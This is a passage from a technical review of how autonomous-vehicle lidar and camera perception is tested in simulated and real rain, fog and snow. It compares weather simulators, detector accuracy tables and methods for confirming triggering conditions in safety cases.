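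The two pairs of numbers are not comparable. For the second pair, Anand and colleagues trained and tested the network within a single real dataset, so it never converted simulated intensities into real ones. The first pair reflects every difference between the simulated city and the real streets, including the materials and the lidar. Comparing clear-weather intensities from the same two sources would show how much of the gap is due to the weather model. The network's training also penalises departures from a physics formula. Anand and colleagues used the formula for rain of 30 millimetres an hour in both kinds of weather, although snow scatters light differently.

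Their detector tests do suggest that intensities matter. They trained PV-RCNN, a lidar detector, on different mixtures of data and measured its average precision for cars in real snow. This score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. With 2,000 real frames, the detector scored 29.6. Adding 2,000 simulated frames with physics-based intensities raised this only to 30.4, but adding the same number with learned intensities raised it to 37.7. Without any real frames, the detector scored 4.1 with physics-based intensities and 6.0 with learned ones. The rain test used simulated rain in place of real data, so it provides no evidence about real rain.

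### Measurements in a weather chamber

In a weather chamber, a tester can change the weather and keep everything else the same. Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, placed a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres in an indoor hall. They recorded it with lidar and radar for five seconds at a time, in artificial rain of 16 or 98 millimetres an hour and in fog with a visibility of 20 or 6 metres.

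They then fitted a coefficient for each sensor and type of weather, which multiplies the attenuation that theory predicts. A value of 1 means the prediction was right. For the lidar, the coefficient was 0.199 in fog and about 1.1 in rain (they print both 1.063 and 1.163). Taken at face value, these coefficients mean that rain weakened the laser about as much as predicted, while fog weakened it about a fifth as much as predicted.

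However, their equation for the received power appears to convert decibels wrongly. If light loses *x* decibels in each direction, the received power should be multiplied by 10^(−*x*/5), but the printed equation uses 10^(−*x*), an exponent five times too large. If their program contains the same error, the coefficient of 0.199 corrects for it, and fog behaved as theory predicts. Rain would then have weakened the signal by more than five times as many decibels as predicted. For a target 44 metres away in the heaviest rain, the lidar would have received 6 to 8 per cent of the clear-air power instead of about 63 per cent.

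A loss that large could not come from drops in the air alone. Weihmayr and colleagues intended the coefficient to cover other effects, including drops on the sensor and changes in how a wet target reflects light. Publishing the program or the raw recordings would show which reading is correct. This matters for the lidar search by Delecki and colleagues because LISA models only drops in the air.

### Detector accuracy in real and simulated rain

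Kilic and colleagues trained three detectors on clear scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and tested them on clear scenes, real rainy scenes and three kinds of simulated rain. They simulated the rain with LISA, with an earlier rain model, and with a fog model that they had adapted to rain. The table gives the average precision for vehicles.

| Detector | Clear | Real rain | LISA | Adapted fog model | Earlier rain model |
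|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.4 | 40.0 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 10.6 |
| Part-A² | 64.1 | 48.5 | 31.8 | 58.8 | 11.9 |
| PV-RCNN | 63.9 | 42.2 | 35.4 | 57.4 | 11.7 |

All three detectors lost more accuracy in LISA's rain than in real rain. The adapted fog model had too little effect, but its results were closer to real rain than LISA's for SECOND and Part-A². The earlier rain model made all three detectors almost useless.

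LISA also reversed the order of the three detectors. Part-A² lost the least accuracy in real rain and the most in LISA's simulated rain, while PV-RCNN did the opposite. An engineer who used LISA to choose the detector that copes best with rain would have picked PV-RCNN, the one that real rain affected most. With only three detectors, the reversal could be a coincidence.

The simulated rain may have been heavier than the rain in the Waymo scenes. Kilic and colleagues drew simulated rain rates from a distribution averaging about 20 millimetres an hour, and Weihmayr and colleagues describe 16 as heavy rain. Kilic and colleagues do not report how hard it was raining in the Waymo scenes.

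The real rainy scenes also contained different traffic. Waymo's stricter score includes vehicles with very few lidar points. Including them lowered the detectors' average precision by 7 to 8 points in clear weather, but by less than 1 point in real rain. Evidently the rainy scenes contained few such vehicles, or few that the score counted. A fair comparison needs the same vehicles in the same places, once in clear weather and once in rain. Kilic and colleagues knew of no public dataset that offered this, and they rely on physical arguments for their claim that LISA is the most accurate model.

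These results are a reason for caution about the rain search by Delecki and colleagues. If LISA exaggerates the effect of rain at a given rate, real rain would cause failures in a smaller share of their scenes than simulated rain did. But nobody can use the table to correct their results, because their detector, PointPillars, was not among the three that Kilic and colleagues tested on Waymo data.

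### Why a good training aid can be a bad test

Developers of weather models usually validate them by training a detector on simulated weather and testing it in real weather. Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors this way and tested them on 786 real scenes in dense fog. Average precision for moderately difficult cars rose by 1.0 to 4.6 points. The best detector, PV-RCNN, improved from 46.0 to 47.4, compared with 77.1 in clear weather. Much of that gap may be impossible to close, because training can't help a detector find a car that returns no lidar points.

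The lidar snow model that places individual flakes gave similar gains. It raised PV-RCNN's average precision in real heavy snowfall from 39.7 to 41.6.

These improvements are real, but they are weak evidence that the simulated weather is accurate, because many kinds of damage to training scans can make a detector rely less on easily lost details. A simulation used for testing has to cause the same errors as real weather, about as often.

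A simulation that is a poor test can still be useful for training. The earlier rain model in the table above cut PV-RCNN's accuracy to 11.7, far below the 42.2 in real rain, so it is a poor test. Yet when Kilic and colleagues trained PV-RCNN on that model's output, its accuracy in real rain rose to 46.7, higher than the 45.0 it reached after training with LISA. Training on the same model's output made the other two detectors worse. In dense fog, training on a cruder simulation that Hahner and colleagues used for comparison gave 43 to 76 per cent of the gains from training on their own simulation.

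Training with simulated snow can help a detector in real fog more than training with simulated fog. Wu and colleagues trained PointPillars with several simulators and tested it in real dense fog. Its average precision for cars was 36.0 without simulated weather, 35.9 with the fog model by Hahner and colleagues, 41.0 with the snow model and 42.1 with WeatherGen. In their own tests, Hahner and colleagues found that their fog model improved PointPillars by about 4 points, so training gains also depend on details such as how many scans the researchers alter.

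Mohamed and Huang asked 22 people to compare camera images from the fog program *Clear2Fog* with those from an older program at the same visibility. The participants judged Clear2Fog's images more realistic in 93 per cent of 440 comparisons. But when Mohamed and Huang used the two kinds of simulated fog to prepare a detector for real fog, they found no significant difference in its accuracy. They suggest that people notice the overall colour and consistency of a scene, while detectors use features of the objects.

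Training only on simulated fog did not improve detection in real fog. On 1,140 real fog images, a detector trained on clear images scored 6.5, one trained on simulated fog of a single density scored 6.3, and one trained on several densities scored 5.9. All three scores are very low, probably partly because the real images came from another dataset, with different cameras and roads. Both fog-trained detectors clearly outperformed the one trained on clear images in simulated fog, so a developer who tested only in simulation would have concluded that the training had worked.

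Whether training on simulated fog helps or hurts a detector can depend on the learning rate. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on simulated fog and then on a small set of real foggy images. With the standard learning rate, these detectors did worse than one trained only on the real images (24.5 and 24.9 against 25.5). With the same simulated fog and a learning rate ten times as high, they did slightly better (25.7 and 26.1). So a weather model that fails to help in training may still be a good test.

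### Similar outputs from different evidence

A detector might correctly report a car in both a real image and its simulated copy, but recognise it by its outline in the real image and by its shadow in the simulated one. Rain that hides the shadow would then cause a failure only in simulation.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They used ten image generators to make synthetic versions of 96 real images from KITTI, a dataset of drives in Germany. They then ran three camera systems on the real and synthetic images. One outputs a steering angle, one marks the drivable area, and one marks lane lines.

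To find the evidence behind an output, their method works as follows:

1. It searches for a small change to the image that shifts the system's output by a set amount.
2. The places where the image had to change most count as the decisive evidence. This gives a map of the image.
3. It averages the map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculates how much the maps of the real and synthetic images differ.

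Agreement in output was almost no guide to whether the evidence was similar. If similar outputs came from similar evidence, agreement in output would have a strong negative correlation with the difference between maps. The correlation was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. On 60 further pairs from other scenes, all three correlations were between −0.08 and 0.

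A null result could also mean that the method measures nothing useful, so Safaei and colleagues tested it on a case with a known answer. They trained one copy of the steering network to base its output on a small patch added to the corner of the image, and another copy to keep using the road. The two copies matched the original network's output equally well. The maps differed about twice as much for the copy that relied on the patch, and its map concentrated on the patch in all 60 test images.

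The outputs rarely agreed well, with average scores of 0.32, 0.45 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the correlations mostly describe pairs on which the system behaved differently anyway. Safaei and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a second method of finding the evidence. Its results correlated strongly with those of the first method for the drivable area (0.87) but barely for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). The second method also showed little relation between outputs and evidence, but neither method can reliably rank one generator above another.

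The study covered single camera images without simulated weather. A similar test for lidar seems feasible. A tester could look for the fewest points whose removal makes the detector stop detecting a car, first in real rain and then in simulated rain. If those points are on the roof in real rain but on the bumper in simulated rain, a search in simulation will find the wrong weakness.

### Failures at the same moments

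None of these comparisons tests the fourth standard for weather. The closest evidence is Tian and colleagues' road tests of Apollo, which reproduced most of the selected simulated violations but used staged sensor faults instead of rain or fog.

Weihmayr and colleagues recorded the same target in the same place in a chamber with and without rain, a comparison that Kilic and colleagues lacked. However, they did not run a neural detector on the recordings. They counted the dummy as detected if it returned at least ten lidar points on average over the recording. If the dummy returns 20 points in half of the frames and 2 in the other half, the average is 11, so the dummy counts as detected, although a detector might miss it half the time. Their standard deviations show that the number of points varies from frame to frame, but not whether low counts occur in consecutive frames, which would make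 a tracker delete the track.

The missing experiment would take fairly little work. A tester could add simulated rain of 16 millimetres an hour to the dry recordings, run the same detector and tracker on these and on the recordings of chamber rain, and compare how many frames each gap in detection lasts. The result would apply to short distances and artificial rain. Weihmayr and colleagues consider repeatable conditions more important than the difference between artificial and natural rain, whereas Kilic and colleagues call for measurements in natural rain.

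### Spray, wet roads, dirty sensors and patchy fog

Real weather also includes effects that the common models leave out.

LISA treats each laser pulse as infinitely short, so the echoes of neighbouring drops never add up. Kilic and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore misses uneven clouds of particles, which include the spray behind a lorry. There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. In one real motorway recording with snow whirled up from the road, only one of four versions of a detector found the vehicle ahead, and it was the one trained with the flake-by-flake snow model and simulated wet roads. Hahner and colleagues mention that exhaust smoke can cause false points like those from fog.

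Lidar records fewer points from a wet road surface, but the effect on car detection is less clear. When researchers added a wet-road model to the snow model used in training, three of seven detectors improved in heavy snowfall and four got worse. A car detector may not need many points on the road. Software that uses lidar to find the road surface would probably be more sensitive to their loss.

The strongest evidence that drops and dirt on the sensor matter is the high rate of violations Tian and colleagues found when they simulated a contaminated lidar cover. The chamber measurements may also support this, if rain really weakened the lidar signal far more than drops in the air can explain. LISA does not simulate drops that stay on the cover and block the same beams for many frames.

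Fog is patchy even in a closed hall. When Weihmayr and colleagues aimed for a visibility of 20 metres, it varied between 17 and 23 metres, which changes the power returned from a target 15 metres away by a factor of about four. A model with uniform fog, such as the one by Hahner and colleagues, cannot simulate a car disappearing in a thick patch and reappearing a second later. Artificial rain was also uneven at 15 metres, so Weihmayr and colleagues excluded the measurements at that distance from their calibration.

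Continuity between frames matters for all of these effects but has been tested the least. Wu and colleagues compared individual scans, Kilic and colleagues measured detection accuracy frame by frame, and Safaei and colleagues explicitly make no claim about behaviour over time. A simulator could match all of their measures and still produce detection gaps too short to break a track.

The sensor's processing can also matter. The lidar in Seeing Through Fog can report both the strongest and the last echo of each pulse. Points that appear in only one of the two lists are probably noise, and removing them improved the detectors' accuracy in dense fog by 0.2 to 0.6 points without retraining. A simulation that outputs only the strongest echo cannot test software that uses both.

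### Physics models or learned ones

LISA can provide the log-likelihood that AST needs for every disturbance. WeatherGen starts from random noise, whose probability is also known, but many different noise inputs can lead to almost the same scan. Calculating the probability of a weather pattern would therefore require adding up the probabilities of all the noise inputs that lead to it.

A more practical drawback of WeatherGen for testing is that it generates new scenes instead of adding weather to a recorded one, so the scenes come without labels showing where the cars are. Wu and colleagues had to label 256 generated scans for each kind of weather before they could train a detector on them. WeatherGen also generates single scans, while a tracker needs a sequence.

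Learned generators would suit methods that need only samples, such as random sampling or diffusion-based failure sampling. The frequency of each disturbance would then come from the training data, and Seeing Through Fog has only about 200 to 3,000 scans for each kind of bad weather. A generator trained on so few scans can reproduce common patterns of missing points, but there is no reason to trust how often it produces the rare patterns that a search for failures depends on.

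A physics model, by contrast, gives an exact probability to a simulated pattern of drops, but that pattern may affect the lidar differently from real rain. The comparison on Waymo data shows how large this difference could be, and a precise log-likelihood does not reduce it.

Combining LISA with a learned network is probably the best option at present. Anand and colleagues already use LISA's method to decide which points disappear or move, and use the network only to change the intensities of the result. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, the log-likelihood of LISA's draws and the labels of the recorded cars remain valid. But the network cannot restore a point that LISA wrongly removed. Fitting LISA's attenuation to chamber measurements, as Weihmayr and colleagues did with their own model, would address that error directly and also preserve the likelihood. They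 warn that each additional fitted coefficient makes a model depend more on the particular measurements and less on physics, so a model with many coefficients might fit one lidar in one hall but fail with a different lidar or hall.

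## Do the failure sequences reveal genuine triggering conditions?

A triggering condition is a kind of situation that can occur again on another road, such as heavy rain with a dark car 50 metres ahead. A failure sequence describes a single run, in which certain lidar points disappeared from certain sweeps and the tracker lost a particular car, so it would not be a triggering condition even if the rain model were perfect.

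Some failure sequences don't reveal a genuine triggering condition. The failure may depend on one exact noise pattern that will practically never recur. It may come from a fault in the simulator, such as a rain model that removes lidar points that real rain leaves in place. The software may also have been about to fail in clear weather, so almost any disturbance would have caused the failure.

### Four tests

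A tester can check for these problems with four tests:

- Fresh draws: the failure recurs when the tester keeps the weather but draws new random noise.
- Weather removed: the failure disappears, or becomes much rarer, when the tester takes away the weather and changes nothing else.
- Stated condition: the tester can describe the cause as a condition of the scenario, with measurable limits, and the description predicts failures in scenes that the search did not use.
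- Real-world evidence: the same failure appears in recordings of real weather or in physical tests.

Rerunning the failure sequences with new random draws or without the weather takes only computing time. Exposing a fault in the simulator requires real-world evidence, because new draws come from the same simulator and removing the simulated rain also removes any faults in it.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial tool that makes a similar comparison. It runs a scenario with and without a potential triggering condition, such as heavy snow. The researchers call it a triggering condition only if it affects the vehicle's performance, and they also look for the level at which it starts to do so. If all the runs are simulated, the result still depends on the simulator.

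### An example with 200 fresh draws

Suppose a search finds two failures in simulated heavy rain, A and B. In both, the tracker loses a car. The tester reruns each scene 200 times with new random noise and leaves out the original sequence, which the search selected because it failed. The runs in clear air keep the lidar's ordinary range noise, since otherwise all 200 would be identical. The numbers are invented:

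| | Runs that fail, out of 200 | Estimated rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A, heavy rain | 60 | 30% | 24 to 37% |
| Failure A, clear air | 5 | 2.5% | 1 to 6% |
| Failure B, heavy rain | 1 | 0.5% | 0.01 to 3% |

For failure A, the rain raises the failure rate by about 27 percentage points, so roughly 55 of the 60 failures would not have happened in clear air. This is strong evidence that the simulated rain makes the tracker lose the car in this scene. It is not evidence about real rain, and it doesn't show that the vehicle would crash.

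Failure B does not support a claim about heavy rain. Even if 200 runs in clear air produced no failure, the difference would not show that rain contributed, because a single failure would be equally likely to fall in either group if rain had no effect. Failure B may still matter, because a failure in 1 of 200 encounters would be far too frequent for a car on the road, and the sequence may contain a more specific cause.

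For example, the sequence might include a large drop close to the sensor that hides the back of the car. The tester can keep this drop and redraw everything else at random. If the failure recurs in 150 of 200 runs, the drop is the likely cause, and the tester can estimate how often such drops occur. If it recurs in only one run, the failure probably depends on the exact noise pattern, though engineers can still use the sequence for debugging.

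All these runs use the same car on the same road. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) treat each recorded sequence as a single independent observation because its frames share the same objects, weather and road. By the same reasoning, 200 draws in one scene give a precise failure rate for that scene but count as only one observation of how rain affects the tracker in general.

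### How the lidar, taxiing and trucking studies perform

None of the three main studies set out to establish triggering conditions, and none of their failures passes all four tests:

| Test | Lidar in simulated rain | Taxiing with altered images | Truck with position errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | Not tried on the sequences found | Failed | Failed |
| Disturbance removed | Passed | Passed | Probably passed |
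| Stated condition | Not established | Partly passed | Failed |
| Real-world evidence | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |

In the lidar study, Delecki and colleagues ignored any failure that also occurred without rain. This is a direct way to isolate the effect of rain, but it can let borderline cases through. The limit on position error is 2 metres, so an error of 1.9 metres in clear weather and 2.1 metres in rain counts as a new failure. Adding a little ordinary range noise to the clear recording would identify such cases.

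The sequences were not rerun with new seeds. The random baseline provides some indirect evidence, since it found failures without a guided search in about 31 of 123 scenes in heavy rain and 27 in lighter rain. But the small difference is surprising if heavy rain is the cause. It may mean that the noise pattern matters more than the rain rate, or that counting scenes with at least one failure is too crude to show the effect. The number of failed runs at each rain rate would help settle this.

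The taxiing failure does not recur when the disturbances are redrawn at random, because random image changes of the same size never caused it. It does disappear without the disturbances, and it is linked to a recognisable circumstance, the gaps between the painted dashes of the centreline. Real taxiways have such gaps, but the failure also required pixel changes calculated by a verification tool. Julian and colleagues suggest testing skid marks and reflective puddles next. If a puddle in a gap also misled the network, an engineer could describe that condition and look for it at an airport.

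The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random noise, so its collisions fail the fresh-draw test. However, they do not depend on exact noise values, because the typical error sequences that Warner and colleagues reconstructed caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The condition they found, that the truck perceives a merging car too far to the left, is an error inside the vehicle, whereas a triggering condition has to describe what in the scenario produces the error. Spray that hides one side of the car might cause this error, but somebody would have to test that with real or simulated sensor data. Warner and colleagues say they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality.

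### An aircraft confused by its own shadow

Another taxiing study shows how a tester can use a list of failures to identify a triggering condition. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing. They used falsification, not adaptive stress testing, and varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position instead of individual pixels. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.

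TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55 per cent of about 4,000 simulated runs, and it left the runway in 9 per cent. Fremont and colleagues plotted its performance against each variable. It did badly in the dim light of early morning and at a junction with another runway, which interrupted the painted lines. It also did badly from 2 to 3 p.m. under a clear sky, which was unexpected because the runway was bright and easy to see.

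When the researchers compared the images, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. They then simulated cloudless days with and without shadows, and the strong afternoon fluctuations disappeared when shadows were switched off.

The shadow failure recurs in many runs, goes away when the cause is removed, and has a clearly described trigger, afternoon sun that puts the aircraft's shadow in view of the camera. It lacks only real-world evidence. Fremont and colleagues also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and reran the failures. The aircraft then always met the requirement, so the network was at fault, not the steering controller.

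Finding the shadow was easier because the search varied conditions that people can name. A search over random seeds returns a list of integers, and the tester then has to work out what the failures have in common.

### Grouping failures and setting limits

*Dynasto* (2026) removes near-duplicate failures and groups the rest by the order of events, such as how another car cuts in. This grouping shows which failures look alike, but not what caused them. ROCAS, described in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), can help narrow down the cause by rerunning a failed scenario with changes to both the software and the physical surroundings.

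A triggering condition also needs limits. In their analysis of a robot that brakes for obstacles, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues define heavy rain as more than 7.6 millimetres an hour. By that definition, every rain rate in the lidar study except 5 millimetres an hour was heavy. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues also add one condition at a time to a scenario with clear weather and a dry road, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify.

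Their entry for heavy rain concerns the wet road, not the lidar. Water lengthens the braking distance, so the robot may hit an obstacle that it detected correctly. Conrad and Schildbach likewise look for triggering conditions of a planner that receives road friction and side wind as inputs. If a tester adds rain to the point cloud but leaves the simulated road dry, the test can miss a collision that requires both a late detection and a slippery road.

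*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes listing, for each driving behaviour, the road and weather variables that make it hardest. A tester could use such a list to choose which variables a search should control.

### Conditions that affect both camera and lidar

Experts can also list possible conditions before any test. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) does this with a hazard and operability study, a method from safety engineering. The method divides the sensor system into parts, such as the light source, the object and the receiver, and gives each part parameters, such as brightness or reflectance. Experts then combine each parameter with guide words like "no", "less" and "more" and ask what each combination would mean in practice.

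An object with "no reflectance" has a very dark surface. A camera detects no texture on it and a lidar gets no signal back, so both sensors can miss it at the same time. Five experts listed 136 lidar hazards of this kind, each linked to a known camera hazard.

Zendel and colleagues then looked for such cases in A2D2, a public dataset of recorded drives. A program picked out 3,455 of about 41,000 frames in which the camera image seemed degraded, and people inspected the matching point clouds. Leaving out the frames where the program was wrong, they found:

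| Problem in the camera image | Frames | Lidar unaffected | Slightly affected | Strongly affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,690 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
| Spray, fog or other particles | 623 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposed dark objects | 94 | 42 | 38 | 14 |

Lidar is a good backup for an overexposed camera, at least in these recordings, where most of the overexposure was bright sky. It is a much weaker backup in spray and fog, which strongly affected the lidar in 29 per cent of the frames where they affected the camera. Many of these cases involved spray from cars on wet motorways, where points were missing from the road and other vehicles. The rain model in the lidar study does not simulate spray.

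In the laboratory, lighting the target with an infrared lamp array had no noticeable effect on the lidar, but shining the array straight at the sensor left gaps in the point cloud. When the lidar scanned an empty acrylic stand, it recorded only 5 per cent of the expected points, and most of those came from the wall behind the stand.

These checks establish that real conditions degrade the data from both sensors. Zendel and colleagues did not run a detector or tracker on the data, so their work does not show which conditions make the software fail. A search could start from their list and test the most plausible entries.

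### Looking for conditions in recorded misses

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) start from objects that a lidar detector missed on real roads, mostly European motorways. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. In the first version, drawn by experts, the chance of missing an object depended on factors such as whether something hid it, whether it was cut off at the edge of the view, and how strongly surfaces reflected.

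The method looks for scenes that the network explains badly:

1. It learns the probabilities from 80 per cent of the data.
2. For each object in the remaining 20 per cent, it looks up how probable the actual result was. A miss is surprising if the object was in full view.
3. It calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of training objects with an equally surprising or more surprising result.
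4. It flags a scene if more than 5 per cent of its objects have a p-value below 0.05.
5. Experts look at the flagged scenes and suggest a missing cause.
6. The new cause goes into the network, and the test runs again. If it flags fewer scenes, the suggestion has support, but the experts make the final decision.

On average, the method flagged 3.7 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. The experts then tested several suggestions:

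| Suggested change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects how much of an object is hidden | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| City or motorway affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Whether a vehicle is moving or parked affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
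| Being cut off at the edge of the view does not affect misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The comparison of city and motorway was inconclusive because only 863 data points came from cities, compared with 199,645 from motorways.

A drop in flagged scenes means the network fits the data better, but does not prove a cause. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third factor might explain the link between traffic density and misses. For example, dense traffic may contain more lorries that hide other vehicles. The experts' suggestions also included errors in the human labels, which are a fault in the test data and not a condition on the road.

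The method needs labels for every suggested cause, and it covers missed objects but not whether they would lead the vehicle to do anything dangerous. It would combine well with adaptive stress testing. A tester could rerun many scenes with random rain, record the rain rate and each car's distance and colour, and use the network to find what distinguishes the runs that fail. The tester could then change the suspected cause in the simulator while keeping everything else the same, which isn't possible with a recording.

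### From the simulator to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether simulated failures also happen with a real car. The car ran Apollo 3.5 and turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, paused and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before pausing, and how long the pause lasted, but not the weather.

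Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2 per cent were unsafe, which meant that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests and repeated them at a track in California with a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform:

| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
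| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was a useful guide because tests that were unsafe in simulation were much more likely to be unsafe on the track. One of them ended with the car hitting the dummy. The safe tests matter as much as the unsafe ones, because without them nobody could tell whether the simulation had identified dangerous cases or the car was often unsafe anyway. But with only two unsafe tests, the success rate of 5 in 8 is very uncertain.

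Outcomes also varied a lot between runs of the same test. In one unsafe test, the smallest distance ranged from 2.1 to 6.2 metres. Part of this variation came from the equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

The causes of the unsafe runs matter more than their number when identifying triggering conditions. Fremont and colleagues traced four of the six unsafe runs to planning, usually because Apollo kept switching between giving way and overtaking. Another came from a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. Only the run that ended in the collision came from perception, when Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Repeated runs of the same test were therefore unsafe for different reasons. To confirm a perception failure, a tester has to compare what the software detected as well as how close the car came to the pedestrian.

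Tian and colleagues' 2025 road tests are newer and deal directly with sensors. But they included no safe simulated scenarios for comparison, so their high reproduction rates could also come from faults that made Apollo fail in almost every scenario.

Track testing is too slow to repeat thousands of failure sequences. At the California track, eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. A team could instead repeat a few conditions that had already passed the faster tests, along with some safe cases for comparison.

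### Evidence from real rain and real crashes

Testing on recordings is cheaper than testing on a track. Patel and Jung tested PointPillars, the type of detector in the lidar study, on real rainy scenes from the same dataset, nuScenes. They trained four copies of the network and rejected a detected car if the copies disagreed too much about it. They set the cut-off for disagreement in clear weather so that, on average, fewer than 10 per cent of the accepted detections in a frame would be wrong.

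With the same cut-off, 9 per cent were wrong in clear weather and 17 per cent in rain. This suggests that rain makes the detector less reliable, but Patel and Jung call rain only a potential triggering condition because the rainy scenes came from different places with different traffic, and the label "rain" covers both falling rain and wet roads. They also had only 24 rainy daytime scenes. When they counted each scene as one observation, they could no longer tell whether the detector met the limit in rain.

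They calculate how many recordings a tester would need. If the true error rate is just above a limit *α*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent recordings is about (1 − *α*)ⁿ. For a limit of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, *n* must be at least 299. Their method needs another 368 recordings to test the chosen cut-off, and more if any recording contains an error. At 20 seconds each, 667 recordings are less than four hours of driving, but the recordings must come from many different places and rainy days.

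Some real-world evidence for the lidar study could come much sooner. Delecki and colleagues used only the 123 clear-weather scenes of the 150 in the nuScenes validation set. Running the same detector and tracker on the rainy scenes they left out would show whether tracks break in real rain as they do in simulated rain. These scenes are too few to estimate a failure rate, but there are enough to look for the same kind of failure.

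Crash investigations provide another kind of evidence. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras, after four reported crashes in poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

Such cases begin with real harm in a real condition, unlike any of the stress tests. But investigators cannot rerun the crash without the glare, so they cannot easily tell whether the car would have crashed anyway. A simulation of the scene could help if it first reproduced what the cameras recorded. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* instead aims to rank possible causes from the recording alone. This avoids rebuilding the scene but prevents investigators from testing a cause by removing it.

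### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable for the whole vehicle. A lost track alone does not show that this risk is too high. According to Patel and Jung, the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not cover others. A low error rate in dry weather therefore can't replace a test in rain.

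Some developers interpret the standard more loosely. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) counts a simulated scenario as a triggering condition if it exposes a weakness that violates a safety constraint, and treats the results as direct evidence for a safety case. These results are good evidence that the developer tested the scenario and recorded the failure, but without fresh draws and a comparison run, they do not show what caused the failure.

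Regulators also ask for evidence about the simulator. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to show that a simulation is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) include a credibility assessment, which covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data and whether it suits the intended use. For a search in simulated rain, the obvious evidence would be a comparison with real rain, using the same lidar and detector. Showing only that the simulator models braking or steering correctly would not be enough.

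The strength of a claim should therefore depend on the tests behind it:

| Evidence | Reasonable claim |
|---|---|
| One failure sequence | The software can fail under this simulated disturbance |
| Frequent failures in fresh draws, few or none without the rain | Simulated rain causes the failure in this scene |
| The same result in many scenes, with measured limits | Rain above a certain rate is a well-supported potential triggering condition |
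| The same failure in real rain, and dangerous behaviour by the vehicle as a result | Rain above that rate is a triggering condition |

Developers don't have to wait for the last row before acting. A single sequence can justify a repair if the repair is cheap. If the detector falls short of its target in rain, Patel and Jung suggest choosing a new cut-off for rain, adding a safeguard elsewhere in the software, or barring the vehicle from driving itself in rain. If the data are insufficient, they advise treating rain as unverified and collecting more data in it. They also warn that a stricter cut-off rejects correct detections along with wrong ones, so the safety case needs a separate limit on missed cars.

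After a repair, the old failure sequences make useful regression tests, but passing them is weak evidence that the underlying problem is gone. When Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on a wider range of simulated images, the share of successful runs rose from 55 to 82 per cent, and the network no longer had trouble with certain times of day and cloud types. They trained a second network on a more evenly spread sample of the same conditions, and it left the runway in only 0.6 per cent of runs. But they repeated the tests across the full range of conditions and found that this network still could not handle the junction with the other runway.
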